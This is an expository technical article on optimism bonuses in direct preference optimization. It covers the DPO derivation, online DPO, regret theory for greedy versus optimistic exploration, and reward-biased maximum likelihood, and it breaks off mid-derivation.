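# Optimism bonuses in direct preference optimization

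## Preference training and the problem of untested responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the other. Online DPO repeats this in rounds, with the annotator judging new pairs of responses that the model writes as it trains. An optimism bonus is an extra term in the DPO loss meant to make the model try responses that could be very good but that nobody has judged yet. Three research groups independently proposed such terms in May 2024, and researchers have since disputed whether the terms are optimistic at all.

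### From comparisons to a loss

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete response. A language model assigns each possible $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and in this role it is called a policy. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Each comparison in the data is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the response preferred by an annotator, who may be a person or another language model, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

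Getting from choices to a quantity that training can maximize takes an assumption about how annotators choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Bradley-Terry model, as most work in the area does. Every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a real number, and the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

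$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. This is a fairly strong assumption, since a single score per response cannot represent annotators who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

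The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward function $r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimizing $-\sum \log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data. They then train the policy to maximize

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

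Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move far. The penalty is needed because a fitted reward is accurate only near the text it was fitted to, and because without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

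This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, one can pull the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

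$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

With this definition, the objective for the prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy, and its objective value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The best policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives probability 0.9 to a response with reward 0 and probability 0.1 to a response with reward 1. The better response's probability rises from 10% to about 23% with $\beta = 1$, and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

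Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses and is far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. Putting it into the maximum-likelihood loss for rewards gives the DPO loss:

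$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

A single minimization now replaces the two stages of fitting a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger weight when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. A baseline without this weight produced summaries that trailed off into long runs of the word "when".

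### The missing zero point

Comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant. Take any reward $r$ and add an amount $c(x)$ that may differ between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x)$$
$$= r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

and every preference probability stays as it was. The best policy stays the same too, because a factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears both in the numerator of $\pi_r$ and in $Z(x)$. For ordinary DPO this freedom is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each family of rewards differing only by such constants contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a search over policies neither misses a family nor counts one twice.

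The freedom to add $c(x)$ to the rewards becomes a problem once an algorithm favours high rewards. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding $c(x)$ raises the best attainable value, $J^\star(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, by the average of $c(x)$. An algorithm that favoured rewards with a high $J^\star$ could therefore increase it without limit by adding larger constants, and the rewards would fit the comparisons equally well, so any optimistic method has to fix a zero point first.

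### Training on fresh comparisons

In the original form of DPO the comparisons exist before training starts, often between responses that some other model wrote. The model being trained drifts away from that data as it improves. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed to collect the comparisons during training instead. In the idealized form that theorists analyse, online DPO starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and repeats four steps:

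1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from the current policy $\pi^{(t)}$.
2. Ask the annotator which response is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Minimize the DPO loss on the enlarged dataset to get $\pi^{(t+1)}$.

Practical versions take shortcuts. Guo and colleagues made one gradient step on each fresh batch and used a larger language model as the annotator, which judged every pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first response. Other set-ups collect responses in bulk. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes rounds with 16 sampled responses per prompt, after which the updated model becomes the base model for the next round.

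Fresh data seem to help a good deal. When human raters compared summaries from Guo and colleagues' online and offline DPO models, online DPO won 64% of the time, lost 8%, and tied the rest. Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate against the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. But some of the gain may come from the change of annotator, because the offline model learned from human labels collected in advance and the online model learned from the labels of a larger AI system.

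### Responses nobody compared

Online collection removes the mismatch between the data and the current model, but it does not directly address responses that the model rarely writes. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and annotators have compared A with B a hundred times and preferred A 73 times. Maximum likelihood sets the reward of A about 1 above that of B. The reward of C does not appear in the loss, so an estimate that puts C ten points below B fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that puts C ten points above A. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Self-Exploring Language Models* with two curves that pass through the same observed points, one of which has a high peak over an untried response.

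A neural network still produces an estimate for C. The same weights score all three responses, so training on A and B also changes the score of C. Under DPO, C's probability also depends on the others because they must sum to one. This generalization may be quite good when C resembles A. Otherwise, the estimate for C reflects the architecture and the starting weights rather than any annotator's judgment.

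If the estimate for C is too high, the policy shifts towards C, annotators see it and reject it, and the next fit lowers the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the policy avoids C, so no comparisons include C and the error can persist indefinitely. With two samples a round and a probability of one in ten thousand, C takes 5,000 rounds on average to appear. Long responses have far smaller probabilities, but many of them may be nearly equivalent, which would make the problem milder than a count of individual strings suggests.

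Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this reliance on the randomness of the model's own sampling "passive exploration" in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Whether it suffices depends on coverage, which is how much probability the data-collecting distribution gives to the responses that good policies produce. Passive exploration may not suffice when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has poor coverage. Xie and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO stays stuck for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$.

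### Regret and optimism

The theory of bandit problems has a standard treatment for this trap. In a bandit problem a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward of that option only. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) measures performance by regret, the total shortfall against always playing the best option. If $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$, $\mu^*$ the highest such average and $a_t$ the choice in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

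$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

Cen and colleagues carry the definition over to preference training by putting policies in the place of options:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J^\star(r^*) - J(r^*, \pi^{(t)})\big].$$

A learner that settles on an inferior choice loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

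Optimism is a way to get such a rate: act on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. With a handful of options this takes simple arithmetic. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $n(a)$ be the number of times the learner has tried option $a$ and $\bar\mu(a)$ the average reward so far. The upper confidence bound is

$$\mathrm{UCB}(a) = \bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n(a)}},$$

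and the learner picks the option for which it is highest. Say that $T = 1000$, and that after 500 rounds option A has an average of 0.60 from 400 tries while option B has 0.50 from 100 tries. The margins are 0.19 for A and 0.37 for B, which gives bounds of 0.79 and 0.87. A greedy learner would stay with A, but the optimistic one tries B. If B goes on averaging 0.50, its bound drops below that of A after about 70 more tries and the learner returns to A. If B is really the better option, those tries reveal it.

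The rule works because the learner's uncertainty about an option limits the loss from wrongly picking it. With high probability, every true average lies within its margin. The best option's true average is then no higher than its own bound, which is no higher than the bound of the option the learner picked. That bound exceeds the picked option's true average by at most twice its margin, so the learner loses at most that much. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for $A$ options, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm does better in the worst case. Exploring on a fixed schedule and then committing to the apparent winner has a worse guarantee, of order $T^{2/3}$.

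### Why a language model has no ready confidence interval

Counting works for two options because each one comes up repeatedly. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so for almost every response $n$ is zero and the margin is infinite. A useful interval has to come from how tightly the data constrain the network weights that score the response.

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019) derived such an interval in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* and proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for it. For a network with $p$ weights, the margin depends on the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to those weights and on the inverse of a $p \times p$ matrix that accumulates these gradients over the options tried so far. The margin is wide when the new gradient points in a direction that earlier gradients did not. In their smallest experiments $p$ was 420. For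 two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, storing and computing the whole matrix already took too much memory and computation, so they kept only its diagonal. For a language model with eight billion weights, the full matrix would have 64 billion billion entries.

Some alternatives need less computation, but each has a drawback. One is to apply the same formula to the last layer alone, which *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) also covers. This makes the matrix manageable for a language model, but the interval then leaves out any uncertainty about what the lower layers have learned. Another approach trains an ensemble of networks and estimates uncertainty from their disagreement. Each network needs a full set of weights, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes, and *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (2023) warns that the networks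 may fill gaps in the data in much the same way, which makes the intervals too narrow where exploration needs them to be wide. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dwaracherla and colleagues that explores with an ensemble of reward models, though Xie and colleagues object that it leaves the language model itself unchanged.

A bandit learner computes the bound for each option and picks the option with the largest one. Even with a perfect interval for each response, a language model would still have to search all possible token sequences for the response with the largest bound.

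According to Cen and colleagues, intervals are hard to build, which is a key reason why earlier online methods, including that of Guo and colleagues, had no exploration mechanism. The three proposals of May 2024 bias the reward estimate as a whole towards high attainable value, which requires no intervals. Because the policy has a closed form, this bias becomes a single extra term in the DPO loss. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, adds the term to online DPO and has a guarantee that holds even when the reference policy has poor coverage. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen and colleagues, uses the term to encourage exploration online and reverses its sign to enforce caution on a fixed dataset. Self-exploring language models (SELM), by Zhang and colleagues, applies the term in a few large rounds of training, with an AI ranker supplying the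 comparisons.

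## When online DPO needs a bonus and when it does not

Whether online DPO can find good responses through its own sampling depends mostly on how $\beta$ compares with the differences in reward. If $\beta$ is small, the best policy may put nearly all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never generates, and online DPO can take exponentially long to find it. If $\beta$ is large, the best policy stays so close to the reference policy that ordinary sampling covers the responses that matter. Theorists have proved versions of both claims. Their results are compatible once the constants are taken into account, even though they lead to opposite conclusions about nearly identical algorithms.

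### An example in which online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues prove the failure with one prompt and two responses. Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward ½, so an annotator who saw both would prefer A 62% of the time. The reference policy gives A the probability

$$\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$$

and gives B the rest. Take any $\beta$ below $(\log 2)/8$, which is about 0.087. Then, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces during the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a value at least 1/8 below the best one.

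Online DPO starts by drawing two responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both are B with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. If both are B, the comparison adds $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$ to the DPO loss whatever the policy is, so every policy minimizes the loss. Xie and colleagues break the tie in favour of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the next round begins exactly as the first did. The chance of going $T$ rounds without drawing an A is $(1-\varepsilon)^{2T}$, which is still about 37% when $T = 1/(2\varepsilon)$, the number of rounds in the result.

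Gradient training would break the tie the same way. A loss that is constant in the policy has zero gradient, so a model that starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays there.

The reference probability of A makes the penalty for switching to A come out at 1/8 for every $\beta$. Let $\pi_A$ be the policy that always writes A. Compared with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it gains

$$J(r^*,\pi_A) - J(r^*,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} - \beta\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} - \frac18 \;\ge\; \frac18,$$

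where the last step uses $\varepsilon \le \tfrac12$. For small $\beta$ the gain is close to 3/8, so the stated shortfall is conservative.

On-policy sampling, which means drawing responses from the current model, does not help here because the current policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which produces B. It fails even though the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the set of policies under consideration includes the best one. The problem is easy for a learner that explores deliberately. A distribution that splits its probability evenly between A and B covers every policy to within a factor of two, and about a hundred comparisons of A with B would probably show which is better.

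### How small β has to be

At $\beta = 0.01$, the reference policy generates A about four times in a million, and online DPO can stay stuck for about 134,000 rounds. This falls to about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and six at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the proposition does not apply, and its formula would give fewer than two rounds anyway.

Xie and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion weights at $\beta = 0.1$, in three iterations of roughly 20,000 prompts each. Taken at face value, their impossibility result does not cover these experiments, because $\beta$ is above the cut-off of 0.087. But that cut-off depends on the constants in the construction. If the reference probability of A is $e^{-0.4/\beta}$ instead, the same argument works at $\beta = 0.1$, and online DPO stays stuck about 0.12 below the best value for 27 rounds, which is still a negligible number next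 to tens of thousands of comparisons.

This conclusion can change with the scale of the rewards. The best policy depends on rewards only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying all rewards and $\beta$ by ten leaves it unchanged. If the rewards are 10 and 5 instead of 1 and ½, online DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ can again stay stuck for 134,000 rounds, and the shortfall is ten times larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 5 means that annotators prefer A 99.3% of the time. So a $\beta$ of 0.1 is small for a prompt on which annotators are nearly unanimous, but fairly large for one on which they are close to evenly split. We would need data on real prompts, not a two-response example, to tell whether typical prompts have a response that almost every annotator would prefer and that the reference policy writes four times in a million.

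Xie and colleagues give two reasons why small $\beta$ matters. It lets a model move far enough from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write something new. It also links the penalized objective to plain reward. If $\beta$ shrinks as the number of rounds grows, the penalty fades and a bound on regret becomes a bound on lost reward. That step fails for any guarantee with a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, because the factor grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. Their guarantee for XPO has no explicit factor of this kind.

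### Why plain sampling can be enough

In October 2025, Wu, Yang and colleagues published the opposing result in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which analyses an algorithm with no optimism. The algorithm is online DPO with two changes. It draws the second response in each pair from the reference policy, and in each round it fits an explicit reward function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, then uses the best policy for that reward, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as the next policy.

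"Greedy" here means that the algorithm uses the fitted reward as it is, with no margin for uncertainty. The policy itself remains random.

The analysis rests on a property of the KL penalty. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does its average under the reference policy, $Z(x)$. Dividing one by the other gives, for every response and every candidate reward function,

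$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

Every policy that could be optimal gives each response a nonzero probability, which is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. An ordinary bandit problem has no such limit, because its best policy always plays the same option.

Let the algorithm choose among $N$ candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Wu and colleagues show,

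$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\; d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

Their main result is stated with part of the constant omitted and a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ shown; the form above comes from the proof. The quantity $d$ is the eluder dimension of the set of reward functions. It measures how often two reward functions that nearly agree on all past pairs can disagree sharply on a new one. For $K$ unrelated options, $d$ is of order $K\log T$.

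Regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows with $\log T$ here, much more slowly than the $\sqrt{T}$ of ordinary bandits, because the objective includes a KL penalty. With this penalty, the shortfall of any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of their difference. Halving the error in the reward estimate therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. In an ordinary bandit, a small error can switch the choice to a worse option, and the loss is then proportional to the error. Squared errors fall roughly like $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$ grows like $\log T$.

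The shortfall depends on the average squared error under a policy between the estimated best policy and the true one, but the data came from the policies of earlier rounds. By the ratio bound, the probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$. A reward function that is accurate on the collected data is therefore also accurate under the intermediate policy, up to that factor, which is why the bound on the shortfall contains an exponential.

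Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with prompts and responses represented by five-dimensional vectors, six possible responses and $\beta = 1$. They compared greedy sampling with an optimistic algorithm that added an uncertainty margin to the reward, at two strengths. The regret curves had nearly the same shape, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher total regret. Greedy sampling also converged with $\beta$ at ½ and ⅓. These values of $\beta$ all impose heavy penalties, so the simulations test the theorem where it is strongest and do not cover small $\beta$.

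### Why the two results agree

The greedy algorithm also gets stuck on the example of Xie and colleagues. It starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, draws both responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, sees only B, and with the same tie-breaking stays at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its regret grows by at least 1/8 per round for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is consistent with the theorem because the constant in front of $\log T$ is far larger than the regret accumulated by then. At $\beta = 0.01$, that constant is about $10^{90}$.

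Wu and colleagues left open whether the exponential factor is necessary or a by-product of their proof. The example largely answers this question. By the end of the stuck phase, the regret is exponential in $1/\beta$, while $\log T$ is only about $1/(8\beta)$, so no bound that grows polynomially in $1/\beta$ and $\log T$ can hold for greedy sampling in general. The right exponent is less clear, since the example gives 1/8 and the theorem gives 2.

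In a slightly different example, suppose that one response has reward 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and that all the others have reward 0. Sampling two responses a round from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes 500,000 rounds on average to produce the good one, whatever $\beta$ is, but how much is lost by missing it depends on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Rounds stuck in the example of Xie and colleagues | Constant in the greedy bound | Probability of the one-in-a-million response under the best policy | Loss per round from never finding it |
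|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not apply | 80 | 2.7 in a million | under 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | does not apply | $5\times10^{10}$ | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 6 | $5\times10^{19}$ | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $10^{90}$ | over 99.99% | 0.86 |

At $\beta = 1$ the learner loses little by ignoring the good response, because the penalty would keep it rare even if its reward were known. This changes near $\beta \approx 0.07$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference probability reaches one. Low regret under a heavy penalty therefore does not show that an algorithm has found the best response. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also caution that logarithmic regret on the penalized objective need not mean optimal regret on reward alone.

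Neither the proposition nor the greedy bound settles whether online DPO needs a bonus in the $\beta = 0.1$ row. The proposition does not cover this case, and the greedy bound has a constant of 50 billion, which is too large to guarantee anything useful for any training run that a laboratory could afford. The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also means, under the Bradley-Terry model, that annotators never prefer the best response to the worst more than 73% of the time. If rewards span a wider range, the exponent in the constant grows in proportion and the bound becomes even weaker.

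### What explicit optimism buys

Optimistic algorithms avoid the exponential factor, at least where the learner can compute a confidence interval. Ji and colleagues studied a bandit with $K$ options and numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their algorithm adds the usual confidence margin to each option's average reward, caps the sum at 1, and uses the result in the formula for the best policy. For $\beta$ above $\sqrt{K/T}$, its regret is at most of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For smaller $\beta$, it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds in both cases.

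Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, put the two approaches side by side. They first improved the greedy guarantee by replacing the eluder dimension with a factor of $\log T$. The new proof applies the ratio bound to all past rounds at once: if every earlier policy is within $e^{2/\beta}$ of the one that matters, then the average error on the past data controls the current error directly. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, and with logarithms of $N$ and $T$ left out, the guarantees compare as follows:

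$$\text{greedy: } \frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{optimistic: } \min\left\{\frac{d}{\beta},\; \sqrt{dT}\right\}.$$

Greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than the eluder dimension $d$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires $d$ to be in the billions. Because $d$ can be very large for a rich set of functions such as a neural network, we can't tell from theory alone which method is better there.

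Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, in which the learner saw numerical rewards. They varied the penalty weight $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005 and ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds. Under strong and moderate penalties, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than the optimistic algorithm. Under weak penalties, greedy sampling could settle on inferior responses, and the optimistic algorithm overtook it. An optimism bonus can therefore do harm, probably because it pulls the policy away from its best estimate when every response already comes up often.

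This comparison is about optimism with explicit confidence intervals, so it does not show that adding an optimism term without such intervals to the DPO loss would give the same benefit at small $\beta$.

### Counting only the top-ranked response

The regret in all these results compares whole distributions. A policy that ranks every response correctly but gives the best one 60% where the optimum gives it 70% still accumulates regret. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that this standard is stricter than many uses require, for instance when a developer uses the learned reward only to pick the best of several outputs. Kang's alternative, temperature-zero regret, looks only at the response that the fitted reward ranks highest:

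$$\text{Regret}_0(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x, y^*(x)) - r^*(x, \hat y_t(x))\big].$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the best response to prompt $x$ under the true reward, and $\hat y_t(x)$ is the response that the fitted reward ranks first in round $t$. If they match, the regret for that prompt is zero, however wrong the other reward estimates are. The responses that the model samples during training do not count toward regret.

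By this measure, the total regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. Kang proves this for the case where both responses come from the current policy, and extends it to online DPO with exact minimization of the loss. The main condition is that under every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. A candidate that ranks the wrong response first then fits the preferences worse by a fixed amount. The chance that it still has the lowest loss after $t$ comparisons falls exponentially with $t$, so the sum of these chances over all $t$ is finite.

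The margin condition is hard to satisfy for text. Kang defends it by arguing that people cannot reliably tell apart responses of nearly equal reward. But a language model can nearly always change one word of its best answer to get another that is about as good, which leaves no clear margin between the two.

The new measure does not remove the dependence on $\beta$ either. The constant contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the average reward under the reference policy. In the example of Xie and colleagues, $B$ is about ½, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor would be $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$. That example formally falls outside the theorem because one of its two candidate policies is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which corresponds to equal rewards for A and B and so has no margin. Replacing that candidate with one that ranks B slightly above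 A would satisfy the condition, but online DPO could get stuck on the new candidate for just as long.

Kang tested the prediction on a simulation like Wu and colleagues', with six responses and $\beta$ at 1, ½ and ⅓. Over 50 runs of 200 rounds each, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. Kang searched for a problem with a clear margin and accepted the 47th candidate, in which the best response led the runner-up by at least 0.27 on every prompt and by 1.9 on average. The reference policy was uniform, so every response started with a probability of one in six and none was rare enough to make exploration hard.

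## How an optimistic reward estimate becomes one extra term in the loss

XPO, VPO and SELM all bias the reward estimate towards high attainable value, an idea that dates from 1982. To apply it to language models, they combine it with the closed-form policy behind DPO and with a rule that fixes the zero point of the reward.

### A bias towards high reward

Kumar and Becker proposed the method for adaptive control, the problem of running a system while still learning how it behaves. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set out the reasoning. A controller that always acts on its maximum-likelihood estimate stops learning about actions that it no longer takes. Its estimate settles on some parameters $\hat\theta$ that correctly predict what happens under its own policy, but perhaps nothing else. Let $J(\phi,\theta)$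 be the long-run reward of policy $\phi$ when the parameters are $\theta$, let $\phi_\theta$ be the best policy for $\theta$, and let $J^\star(\theta) = J(\phi_\theta,\theta)$. If the true parameters are $\theta^*$, then

$$J^\star(\hat\theta) = J(\phi_{\hat\theta},\hat\theta) = J(\phi_{\hat\theta},\theta^*) \le J^\star(\theta^*).$$

The middle equality holds because $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ agree on everything that happens under $\phi_{\hat\theta}$. The final estimate can therefore underestimate the best achievable value but never overestimate it. Reward estimates for a language model's untested responses have the same problem, since overestimates get corrected but underestimates persist.

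Kumar and Becker's remedy was to add $\alpha(t)\,J^\star(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood after $t$ observations. The weight $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit, so the bias persists, but more slowly than $t$, so the data still determine whatever they can. The method is called reward-biased maximum likelihood, and it predates Lai and Robbins's upper confidence bound by three years.

For a simple bandit one can see exactly what the bias does. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, derive the rule for rewards with Gaussian noise. Suppose that an option has averaged $p$ over $N$ tries, and set the noise variance to one. Assuming that its true average is higher by $\delta$ costs $N\delta^2/2$ in log-likelihood and gains $\alpha\delta$ from the bias. The best compromise is $\delta = \alpha/N$, and the learner ends up picking the option with the largest

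$$p + \frac{\alpha}{2N}.$$

The $N$ in this formula comes from the likelihood, not the bias term, because a shift of a given size worsens the fit more when there are more observations. In the earlier bandit example, with averages of 0.60 over 400 tries and 0.50 over 100, the learner switches to the less-tried option once $\alpha$ exceeds about 27.

Later work extended the rule to richer models. In linear bandits, Hung and colleagues found that the squared width of the usual confidence interval appears in the formula without being added explicitly, and they proved a regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ with $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$. Hung and Hsieh (2022) obtained a similar rate for neural networks in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, again with no confidence intervals in the main version of the algorithm.

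Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed the version closest to the language-model bonuses in *Maximize to Explore*. They point out that Kumar and Becker guaranteed only eventual convergence and treated estimation and policy optimization as separate steps. Their algorithm instead maximizes a single weighted sum of fit and best attainable value. The weight is fixed in advance, and the algorithm uses no ensembles or confidence sets. They proved that, for a broad class of problems, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Cen and colleagues applied this approach to preference data, and their proof follows the same logic.

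### The derivation

Let $\ell(r)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The optimistic estimate is

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{\ell(r) - \alpha\,J^\star(r)\big\}, \qquad J^\star(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

Evaluating $J^\star(r)$ seems to require training a new policy for every candidate reward. We also have to fix the free constant in the reward before we can use the optimistic reward estimate.

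Cen and colleagues deal with the constant by restricting the set $\mathcal R$. They choose a distribution over responses before training, the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and admit only rewards that average zero under it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=0.$$

This is a single condition across all prompts, so the rewards can still shift up on some prompts and down on others. These shifts are harmless because they also cancel in $J^\star$, which averages over the same prompts.

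The other obstacle disappears once the closed-form policy goes in. Rearranging the DPO relation between a reward and its best policy gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $y$, so the left-hand side has the same value for every response to a given prompt. Its average is therefore the same whichever distribution the responses come from. Since $J^\star(r)$ is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ over prompts,

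$$\begin{aligned}
J^\star(r) &= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\\
&= -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].
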